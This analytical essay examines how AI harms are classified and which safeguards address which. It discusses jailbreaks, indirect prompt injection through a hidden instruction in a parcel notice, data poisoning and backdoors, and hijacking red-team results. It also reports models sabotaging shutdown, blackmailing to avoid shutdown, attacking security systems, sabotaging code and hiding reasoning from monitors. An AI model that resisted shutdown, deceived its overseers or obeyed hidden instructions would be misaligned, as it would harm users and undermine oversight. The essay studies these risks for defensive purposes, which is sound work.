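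O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side don't help anyone decide where a measure belongs. Narayanan and Kapoor's later position is closer to this than the title of their earlier piece was. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad range of defences, including model alignment. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected part, to become central because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

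### Teams of well-behaved agents

Leveson's claim that sound parts can make an unsafe system is fairly easy to test on AI agents, because a researcher can run the same model alone and in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had favoured. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

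With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two. In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a single task, would therefore have been a poor guide to how it behaved in a team on a different task.

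Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it endangered patients and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models. This fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, which accounted for 84% of the gap. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

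The 84% figure is a statistical association, so some other effect of teamwork may have contributed to it. The model that read the transcripts also had the outcome of each run, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Still, the explanation is plausible. A programmer agent that keeps to its own part of the code is following instructions, and one that rewrote other agents' code without permission might be dangerous in another way.

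Most of the obvious remedies failed. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program before dividing the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent in the sepsis task and within a few points of it in the recommender task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

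The written requirements did not lead to more testing, so they seem to have worked by making the agents more cautious. In ten further tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with things such as evading sanctions. Teams with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on these tasks.

Leveson lists diffusion of responsibility among the causes of the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, so the parallel with human organisations is reasonable. In *NIST RFI Response*, a Future of Life Institute submission, Mallah (2026) had warned that certifying agents one at a time would create a false sense of security. The experiment supports his warning, at least for Claude models with conflicting goals. It supports the wider claim about people and institutions less, because every team member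 was an AI agent.

### What a regulator can test

A regulator may accept all this and still find it hard to use, because it needs something it can test and someone it can hold responsible. A model has a version number and a developer, but thousands of firms may each have connected it to different tools, making many different systems to judge. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that responsibility would be much clearer if safety were a property of the model, and that nobody has a good way to divide liability for misuse.

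Singhal would hold people and institutions accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This is sensible, but it excludes most of the people his argument brought in. A woman whose old blog post ended up in the training data, for example, had no knowledge of the model and no power over it. That leaves mainly the developer, the deployer and the user, whom existing laws already address. One of his proposals would give a regulator a clear target, though it also starts with the model. It would require a developer that keeps its training secret to show that its model did not cause a reported harm.

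Models also misbehave in ways that no deployer chose. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which an older OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Singhal could correctly reply that people trained these models and designed the tests, but that doesn't explain why models differ. In OpenAI's tests with traps, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding security systems and Astra never did, although the surroundings were alike. The difference there came from the model. In the sepsis task, it came from the organisation, since the model stayed the same. Leveson's theory fits both results, because she wants constraints on how components behave as well as on how they interact.

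The reply therefore refutes the claim that governance begins in the wrong place. Singhal himself accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary, calls a model's capabilities a reasonable starting point, and leaves open how well the frameworks work. His objection to letting developers alone decide which risks are tolerable still holds, and a legislature can act on it by setting the tolerable level of risk itself. The claim that a model's test results cannot establish the safety of the deployed system also holds. A regulator can act on that claim by testing an agent with the tools and permissions it will have in use and the other agents it will work with, and by requiring the deployer to name a person with authority over the whole system.

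Singhal asks that incident reports record who decided as well as what the model did, and this is also practical. A report on the misread request would record both that the agent sent the whole mailbox and who at Anna's firm had allowed it to forward mail without asking her.

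## Where jailbreaks and prompt injection belong

If the agent had obeyed the stalker at once, a report on the incident would be easy to label as misuse. But if the agent refused and he then persuaded it with the story about an internal investigation, he still wanted to hurt Anna, and he also defeated a protection that the provider had built in. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether this is misuse, an attack on the system or both.

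They disagree less about the parcel notice. Most of those that have a category for attacks would put it there, but the term "prompt injection" is used for different things. Hoffmann writes that jailbreaks rely on "prompt injection attacks", by which she means prompts that users type themselves. Lin and colleagues also use the term for getting round a model's safety filters. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish indirect prompt injection from direct prompt injection, which comes from the system's main user. A count of "prompt injections" might therefore include the stalker's prompts, the parcel notice, or both.

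### Who attacks whom in a jailbreak

Vassilev and colleagues treat a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, for instance to enable misuse, and the victim as the owner who set the restrictions. In an indirect prompt injection, the victim is often the user.

Hoffmann also lists jailbreaking under attacks, though often as a means to misuse. Her scheme gives the stalker two labels, one for defeating the provider's safeguard and one for what he did to Anna. This suits her data, because the attacks that did real harm were often attempts to evade a model's safeguards. If she had counted jailbreaks only as misuse, her attack category would have consisted largely of security researchers' experiments.

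Lin and colleagues classify by intent and put both jailbreaks and prompt injection under security. They define the attacker as anyone who means harm and the target as an "asset", such as the model, its data or the work it does. This rule is quick to apply when the intent is plain. But it does not distinguish the stalker, who was giving orders to an agent his firm had put in his charge, from the sender of the parcel notice, who had no right to give it orders.

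Intent is often unclear, too. Rescorla points out that a user may unknowingly ask a chatbot for something it isn't supposed to do. Systems also refuse some innocent requests, which gives users a reason to insist. Suppose Anna asks the agent to summarise a letter from her doctor, the agent refuses because the letter mentions drug doses, and she rephrases her request until it complies. Lin and colleagues would class this as a safety matter because nobody meant any harm, but under the definition by Vassilev and colleagues it is an attack because she deliberately got round a restriction.

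### Attack and misuse as separate questions

Much of the disagreement disappears if attack and misuse are treated as separate questions about a case. An attack is something a person does to a system and misuse is something a person does with it, so a case can be one, both or neither.

| | Someone misuses the system | Nobody misuses the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone attacks the system** | A fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a crime | A researcher gets round a refusal out of curiosity and harms nobody |
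| **Nobody attacks the system** | A fraudster openly asks an unrestricted model for the same help | A model misreads an ordinary request |

A provider that counted only attacks would miss a fraudster who uses an unrestricted model, even though he has the same aim as one who needs a jailbreak, gets the same text, and causes his victims the same losses. The provider could even reduce its count of jailbreaks to zero by removing every refusal from its model.

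Whether the researcher belongs in the table depends partly on permission. Companies pay people to jailbreak their models, and it would be odd to call someone an attacker for using an attacker's technique at the owner's invitation and in the owner's interest. An uninvited researcher does attack the system, at least as Vassilev and colleagues use the word, even if he then tells the provider what he found.

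Keeping the questions separate also helps in the stalker's case. Until the agent refused him, he was misusing it without attacking it, like the fraudster with the unrestricted model. Once he had persuaded it to comply, he had also attacked it. His purpose was the same throughout, so a safeguard against that purpose, such as requiring a second person to approve access to a colleague's mail, would have helped whether or not the agent refused at first. Better training against invented excuses would have helped only if it had refused.

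### A private copy of an open model

Vassilev and colleagues define misuse enablement in terms of restrictions "imposed by the GenAI system's owner". These restrictions include trained refusals and the system prompt, which is the instructions that an application's builder places ahead of whatever the user types. A company that runs its own model on its own computers is clearly the owner. When a small firm builds a chatbot on another company's model, the firm may have written the system prompt while the other company trained the refusals. Either business could then be considered the owner, but the customer who jailbreaks the chatbot could not.

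The phrase "attack on an AI system" fits badly when someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and runs it on their own computer. That person owns the system and decides which restrictions to keep, so removing them isn't a break-in. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless list retraining the model to stop refusing requests among the attacks, under the name "fine-tuning circumvention."

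The developer trained the refusals, but it is hard to count as the "owner" here because it has given the weights away. When somebody retrains a copy, the developer loses no secrets and its own copy works as before. Treating the developer as the owner would also make the label "attack" depend on who did the retraining. Rescorla reports that uncensored versions of popular open models are already widely available. A fraudster who retrained the original model before asking a question would have carried out an attack, but one who downloaded an uncensored version and asked the same question would not have.

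It seems better to say that both of them misuse a system without attacking one. A toxicologist who removes the refusals from her own copy of a model because they interfere with her work neither misuses nor attacks it. Replacing "the system's owner" with "whoever runs the system, if that is someone other than the user" would give these results without changing how jailbreaks on hosted chatbots are classified. Someone who steals a model and retrains it has attacked the owner by stealing it, not by retraining it.

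Vassilev and colleagues still have a good reason to include the technique. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how easily others can remove its refusals, and the researchers who study this are largely the same ones who study jailbreaks. Including a technique in a catalogue for engineers doesn't imply that every use of it is an attack.

### Who supplied the input, whose rules were broken and who was hurt

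The parcel notice shows a weakness in the two-by-two table. Its sender attacked the agent and used it to harm Anna, so he belongs in the same cell as the fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot. But a provider can close the fraudster's account, while the sender may not have an account to close. It would be worse to reserve the word "misuse" for a system's own users, because the parcel notice would then be grouped with the curious researcher who harmed nobody.

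Three questions about the people involved separate these cases better.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the input? | The user | An outsider, in material the system reads | An outsider, in the training data |
| Whose rules were broken? | The provider's | The user's, and often the provider's | The developer's |
| Who was hurt? | Often a stranger, sometimes nobody | Usually the user | Depends on what the attacker planted |

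Knowing who supplied the input helps an engineer decide whether to monitor the user's account, the boundary between the agent and text from third parties, or the sources of training data. Knowing whose rules were broken shows who may be able to enforce them, for example by suspending an account. Someone also has to tell the person who was harmed. After an indirect prompt injection, that person is usually a customer whose contact details the provider has, but a jailbreak may harm someone who has never heard of the provider.

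The question about input has to be who wrote the part that caused the trouble. If Anna copies the parcel notice into the chat and asks whether it is genuine, she has supplied the text but did not write the instruction hidden in it. This test also resolves an inconsistency in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, who define a jailbreak as something the main user does but also list jailbreaking among the techniques available to outsiders who hide instructions in documents. If an outsider wrote the instruction, the case is an indirect prompt injection, whatever the technique.

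Poisoned models are harder to classify because they may involve two inputs, months apart. In one type of poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker plants a phrase in the training data that anyone can later use as a jailbreak. The poisoner has attacked the developer, and a fraudster who types the phrase commits a jailbreak, even if the two have never met. In another type, a trigger word makes the model summarise a document wrongly. A user who happens to type that word has done nothing wrong and is probably the victim. The poisoning is much the same in both types, so the three questions work only if an investigator asks them separately about the training data and the later prompt.

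The developer may never have handled the poisoned data. Attackers can publish a trained model with a hidden trigger, and researchers have found that some triggers survive further training by the people who download the model. A company that builds on such a model is both a victim of the attack and the supplier of a dangerous product.

The questions can also distinguish between two cases that Hoffmann classes as misuse. One is the mislabelled oven pictures in Google's image search, which resemble the parcel notice. The other is a campaign on TikTok in which trolls reported posts by members of minority groups until the platform's software removed the posts. Unlike the groups behind the oven pictures, the trolls submitted false reports through a channel meant for users, and they hurt other users.

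It is less clear whose rules the people who labelled the ovens broke, since anybody may put a captioned picture on a web page. It is also unclear whether Anna broke a rule when she insisted on a summary of her doctor's letter. The agent refused, but its provider probably never intended to forbid such summaries. The question about rules is the least reliable of the three, because providers leave many of their rules unwritten and models apply them unevenly.

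### What companies pay people to report

Companies have to classify these cases when outsiders report them. Many run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws and disclosing them privately.

In March, OpenAI (2026) added a public safety bounty to its existing security bounty. The new bounty covers cases in which text from a third party hijacks "a victim's agent" at least half the time and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's information. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI therefore separates prompt injection from jailbreaks roughly as one would by applying the questions about input and victims.

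The names of the two programmes are less helpful. Lin and colleagues would call a hijacked agent a security problem because it involves an adversary, but OpenAI puts it under safety. OpenAI created the safety bounty for risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, and its staff can move reports between the two programmes. The safety bounty also covers other harmful actions by agents if the person reporting them can show plausible and material harm. The misread request might therefore qualify, even though it involved no attack.

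Google's AI bug bounty appears to exclude prompt injection as a category but cover some of the harmful actions it can cause. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the bounty for flaws in the company's AI products. SecurityWeek reported that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists "rogue actions" first among the flaws Google pays for, such as changing someone's account or data without permission. One example is an indirect prompt injection in which a poisoned calendar event could open a victim's smart shutters and turn off the lights.

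This is probably because Google classifies reports by what happened rather than by technique. It treats a user getting a chatbot to write something hateful in his own conversation as a content problem, but hidden text that makes an assistant act on someone else's account as a flaw. Google still wants to hear about jailbreaks, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes its managers asking people to report them through the product's feedback function. Google's earlier rules also applied a test of severity, excluding harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer that was available online (Google, 2023).

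OpenAI makes an exception for jailbreaks that could contribute to a catastrophe. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety test. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a later version into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for such a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Google's AI bounty pays at most $30,000, including bonuses. A jailbreak that produces rude language earns nothing at OpenAI. It would still get the same answers to the questions about input and rules as one that produces instructions for a weapon, because those questions identify the parties and don't measure the danger.

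If AI companies shared a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, they could agree on how urgent a jailbreak is while still disagreeing about whether to call it misuse or an attack. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported that the US government used export controls in June 2026 to pull a new Anthropic model. When Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model available again after a suspension, it published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreaks, developed with partners in Glasswing, its programme for securing software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

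### Which flaws get a number

Security specialists also keep a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in which each listed software flaw has its own number, so that customers, suppliers and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, often for flaws in their own products. OpenAI is one of these organisations, and Anthropic became another on July 28, 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*.

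Under a policy from November of the previous year, OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks, invented facts or ways around its content rules. It also generally assigns none to flaws on its own servers, because it reserves the numbers mainly for software it distributes. An outsider who hijacks an agent running on those servers could therefore expose a flaw that earns a safety bounty reward but never appears in the CVE catalogue.

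NVIDIA argues that models should stay out of the catalogue because CVE numbers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas any model will be open to hostile prompts if people have unrestricted access to it. A number for that weakness would give customers no fix to install. The CVE Board, which governs the catalogue, has considered a similar position. According to its minutes (2025), a working group drafted guidance on when problems such as prompt injection should get a number, and stressed that most of them arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. By this reasoning, the model's general tendency to follow instructions would not qualify for a number, but the program that let Anna's agent forward mail after reading a stranger's text might, because its maker could add a barrier.

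The results can look odd, since a flaw that reveals a chat assistant's system prompt has a CVE number and a jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biological safeguards does not. In November 2026 a database run by CIRCL linked 29 CVE entries to the general class of weakness that covers prompt injection. The system prompt flaw is one of them. It was published on November 11 and affects a chat assistant in a product called OpsTree REMS. A logged-in user can get the assistant to reveal the prompt, so the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak. Rescorla quotes OWASP's advice that builders should not treat a system prompt as a secret, which makes it hard to say who would be hurt.

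Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw can also depend on a warning in the instructions. According to Vulners, another database, the organisation responsible for one entry about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rejected it in 2026 because the behaviour was documented, with an explicit warning to use the mode in question only in trusted folders. For the purposes of the catalogue, behaviour that a supplier has described and intended is not a flaw, even if it could help an attacker when a user ignores the warning.

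Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a team of AI agents to sort CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. Such a study can show which weaknesses suppliers and researchers have registered, but not how often people jailbreak models, because the largest providers may keep jailbreak reports in private programmes. It also will not include misuse that required no jailbreak, such as fraud committed with a model that never refused a request.

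## Do safeguards against one kind of harm work against another?

A wrong label in a catalogue of flaws may do no harm, but it matters more when a firm uses the label to choose a safeguard. Suppose Anna's employer decides that her mail leaked because the model wasn't capable enough, and buys a better one, when in fact the model had followed instructions hidden in the parcel notice. The new model will prevent another such leak only if it also happens to resist hidden instructions.

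Blurred categories therefore do more harm the more each safeguard is limited to one cause. Closing the stalker's account does nothing about misread requests, for example, while the cap on forwarded messages helps in all of Anna's cases. Most safeguards fall between these two, and for several of them only an experiment can show how well they work against other causes.

### Eight safeguards and four kinds of harm

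The table compares eight common safeguards across misuse, mistakes, misalignment and system attacks. Entries marked E rest on an experiment or a real case, and entries marked R rest on reasoning about how the safeguard works. Someone may have tested a safeguard even where its entry is marked R.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Mistakes | Misalignment | System attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps, but some jailbreaks succeed (E) | Little effect (R) | Helps if the training includes tools (E) | Not enough against hidden instructions (E) |
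| Account checks and bans | Help on hosted models only (R) | No effect (R) | No effect (R) | Little effect if the attacker has no account (R) |
| Input filters | Catch recognisable requests (R) | Little effect (R) | Little effect, as the input may be innocent (R) | Catch familiar attacks better than new ones (R) |
| Least privilege | Limits damage unless the user sets the permissions (R) | Limits damage (R) | Limits damage (R) | Limits damage (R) |
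| Human approval of serious actions | Helps if someone other than the user approves (R) | Helps only if the approver really checks (E) | Helps if the approver can see what the action will do (R) | Helps on the same condition (R) |
| Alignment training | May help a malicious user if it makes the model more obedient (R) | Little effect (R) | Helps, sometimes only in cases like those in the training (E) | Uncertain (R) |
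| Protection of model weights | Keeps thieves from misusing a copy (R) | No effect (R) | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out (R) | Hinders theft but not hidden instructions (R) |
| Checks on training data | Can remove dangerous knowledge (R) | Can remove errors (R) | Help (E) | Can catch poisoning but not hidden instructions (R) |

Only six of the 32 entries are marked E. OpenAI's jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused most but not all requests, support the entry on refusals and misuse. The entry on approval and mistakes is based on the English-test scandal, in which ETS staff confirmed more than half of the results that very unreliable software had flagged. The other four are based on experiments with hijacked agents and with alignment training.

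The last column groups together attacks that need different safeguards. Protecting the weights helps against theft and checking the training data helps against poisoning, but neither would have stopped the parcel notice from working. A firm can therefore correctly classify a case as a system attack and still choose the wrong protection.

A safeguard also works only where it is switched on. Anthropic has filters, called classifiers, that are meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The filters were the right kind of safeguard for misuse, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had misclassified the risk, but for eleven months they did not cover a large group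 of users.

### One failure in 10,000 tasks

Developers test for mistakes by giving a model many ordinary tasks and counting the failures. A good result on such a test gives little assurance that the model will withstand attacks.

Suppose an agent misreads one request in 10,000. The chance that it handles 1,000 requests in a row correctly is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%. A developer who runs 1,000 ordinary tests therefore has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing any failure, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance.

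The developer's customers will see the failure before long. A firm whose 200 employees each give the agent one task per working day reaches 50,000 tasks in about a year. The firm should expect five failures in that time, and if the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 99.3%. If the developer then reduces the rate to one in 100,000, the firm can expect one failure every two years, which it may decide to accept.

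At a failure rate of one in 10,000, an attacker who can make 50,000 independent tries also has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, which may be all he needs. At the lower rate of one in 100,000, he would still have a 39% chance. Even these figures understate the risk, because they assume that he picks his emails at random. The rate of one in 10,000 applies to ordinary requests, but an attacker looks for wording that makes the model fail, and he might find wording that works half the time. He can then send it to every firm that uses the same agent.

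A developer can't sample next year's attacks, because attackers will adapt to whatever defence she installs this year. The closest substitute is to have skilled people attack the system and see how far they get.

### New attacks on the same model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes how CAISI, the NIST centre that later asked the public how to secure agents, did this with Britain's AI Security Institute. The researchers used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the university ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, a user gives an agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across material containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting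 such attacks.

The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases. The researchers then wrote attacks specifically for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the three settings other than office work.

Both tests used the same model. A buyer who knew only the lower figure would have thought it fairly safe, particularly since it had resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor did. The model dates from 2024, so the percentages don't show how often attackers hijack current agents. But a low figure on old attacks can still mislead, because any fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers learn what is in it.

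CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. It used five tasks an attacker might set, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%.

That increase is smaller than it would be if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, since an attacker with 25 attempts would then almost never fail. Some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time and others succeeded nearly every time. When an attack keeps failing, rewording it would therefore probably help the attacker more than repeating it another hundred times. The average success rate is also a poor measure of damage, since stealing the files succeeded less often than most of the other tasks but would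 have hurt the user far more.

About a year later, a public competition provided a much larger test. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so even one that was very hard to hijack could have failed at least once. The differences between models are more informative. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

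A more capable model will probably misread fewer requests, but Anna's employer can't count on it to resist another hijacking attempt like the parcel notice. The firm would have to check hijacking test results separately, preferably from tests using attacks that had already beaten the most resistant models. In the competition, such attacks often worked on less resistant models too, whereas attacks that beat those models were less likely to work on more resistant ones.

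### How far alignment training carries over

Misalignment is hard to test for because it resembles both accidents and attacks in some ways. As with an accident, no outsider is looking for a weakness, but a model with its own aim may behave differently when it recognises a test. A developer can also train a model to pass a particular test without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic ran into this problem after it found that models in fictional dilemmas would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on two older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to find out which training would stop this. The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of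 an AI refusing to act unethically. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

The rate of misaligned behavior on the test fell to about 3% when the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as many of these examples. But training on scenarios like the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky, because the developer loses a way to detect misalignment while most of the misalignment remains.

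Training on material quite different from the tests worked better. One set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, produced the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Claude rewrote each answer in the set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

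When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of their harmlessness training consisted of conversations with users. This had been enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare the models to act well as agents. Kutasov and colleagues then added descriptions of tools to the same training. Misaligned behaviour in the agent tests fell substantially, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools did not help answer them. Training for conversations with users therefore protected against a model's own misconduct only after the researchers made the practice situations look more like an agent's work.

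These are a company's experiments on its own older models, and the tests use fictional scenarios. They show what well-designed training can achieve. Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful about what training usually achieves. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if the successful methods are still exceptions.

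In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe newer frontier models that still sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. They count the help with fraud as an alignment failure. If a user asked for that help, it would also be misuse. A developer might then reasonably respond by improving either refusals or alignment training, which in such cases are nearly the same safeguard.

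Monitoring also seems to cover several causes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might notice a plan to forward Anna's mail whether the plan came from a stranger's email or from the model's own bad aim. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This probably weakens monitoring more against misalignment than against the parcel notice, because a filter can still look for the stranger's instruction in the email, but a model's own aim may leave no trace in any text. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

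### When limited ability is the main protection

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, but much of that argument currently depends on the models themselves rather than on safeguards. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. One claim concerns deliberately engineered misalignment, which would begin as a system attack and result in a misbehaving model. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

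Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk is indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

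The review was "relatively lightweight" because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An earlier review, by METR (2026) in March, had raised a similar doubt. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such use is good evidence about mistakes, which turn up at a steady rate in ordinary work, but weaker evidence about a model that would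 misbehave only when the stakes were high, because few users put it in that position.

A model's inability to do something dangerous protects against misuse, misalignment and hijacking, which is why the company thresholds are useful. It doesn't protect against mistakes, since a less able model makes more of them. When the model gains that ability, the protection disappears for all three causes at once, and the developer then depends on refusals, alignment training and defences against hijacking, which may not be equally effective.

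### What each safeguard costs honest users

Safeguards against misuse also tend to block legitimate users, a drawback the table leaves out. Poisoners and toxicologists often want the same information, so a model that refuses to give it to poisoners will tend to refuse toxicologists too.

The problem is worse when malicious users are rare. Suppose ten in a million biology questions come from people planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the innocent questions will block about 10,000 harmless questions. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance arises whenever honest users greatly outnumber malicious ones. A developer can justify blocking that many harmless questions to prevent biological attacks, since a single one might kill thousands of people, but probably not to prevent rude jokes.

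In a public reply to critics, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, counts the company's strong biological safeguards among the safety measures that have cost it commercially. He also says that Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Amodei has an interest in presenting the company as willing to make sacrifices, but a filter that turns away paying scientists would probably reduce sales.

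Resisting hidden instructions should inconvenience honest users much less than safeguards against misuse do, because hardly anyone wants an agent to obey text hidden in a stranger's email. Anna might tell her agent to do whatever the auditor's message asks, but she can confirm such exceptions one at a time. The developer can also use an instruction's source to help judge whether the agent should follow it. This doesn't help against misuse, because the stalker and an honest administrator both type their instructions themselves.

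An overly broad category can therefore make a model less useful even when the safeguard works. If a provider classifies both jailbreaks and parcel notices as "malicious prompts", it may respond to a wave of hijackings by making the model more likely to treat any text as malicious. That would stop some hijackings but also block a lot of legitimate work. A rule that incoming mail may never trigger the forwarding tool might stop more hijackings without affecting Anna's own requests.

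Alignment training can involve the opposite trade-off, because an agent that obeys honest users also helps the stalker unless it is trained to consider Anna too. The advice conversations that worked well for Kutasov and colleagues may help here, since the AI in them has to weigh a user's reasonable goal against other people's interests. It would take a separate test to find out whether they also make a model harder to misuse.

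### Safeguards without a stated purpose

Published guidance gives firms uneven help in matching safeguards to causes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) gathered 831 safeguards from 13 documents, including NIST's Generative AI Profile, a draft of the EU code of practice and a Californian bill. The documents did not say which type of risk many of these safeguards were meant to address. The researchers give no count, but they call the omission a problem because someone worried about misinformation probably needs a different safeguard from someone worried about dangerous abilities.

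Two exceptions are NIST's profile, which connects some risks with measures, and a 2024 catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, which links each source of risk to measures against it. The MIT researchers considered sorting their own collection of measures by risk, but chose a combination of when in a system's life a measure applies and whether it concerns the technology or the organisation. Their four groups are governance, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency.

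A safeguard doesn't always need to specify which kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Of the safeguards in the collection, 127 involve testing and auditing and another 125 involve risk management, together about 30% of the total. Firms do much of this work to find out which risks they have, so it would be strange to limit it to one cause of harm. But a firm can follow guidance to carry out "testing" and test only for mistakes. The hijacking experiments show how misleading the results of such tests could be.

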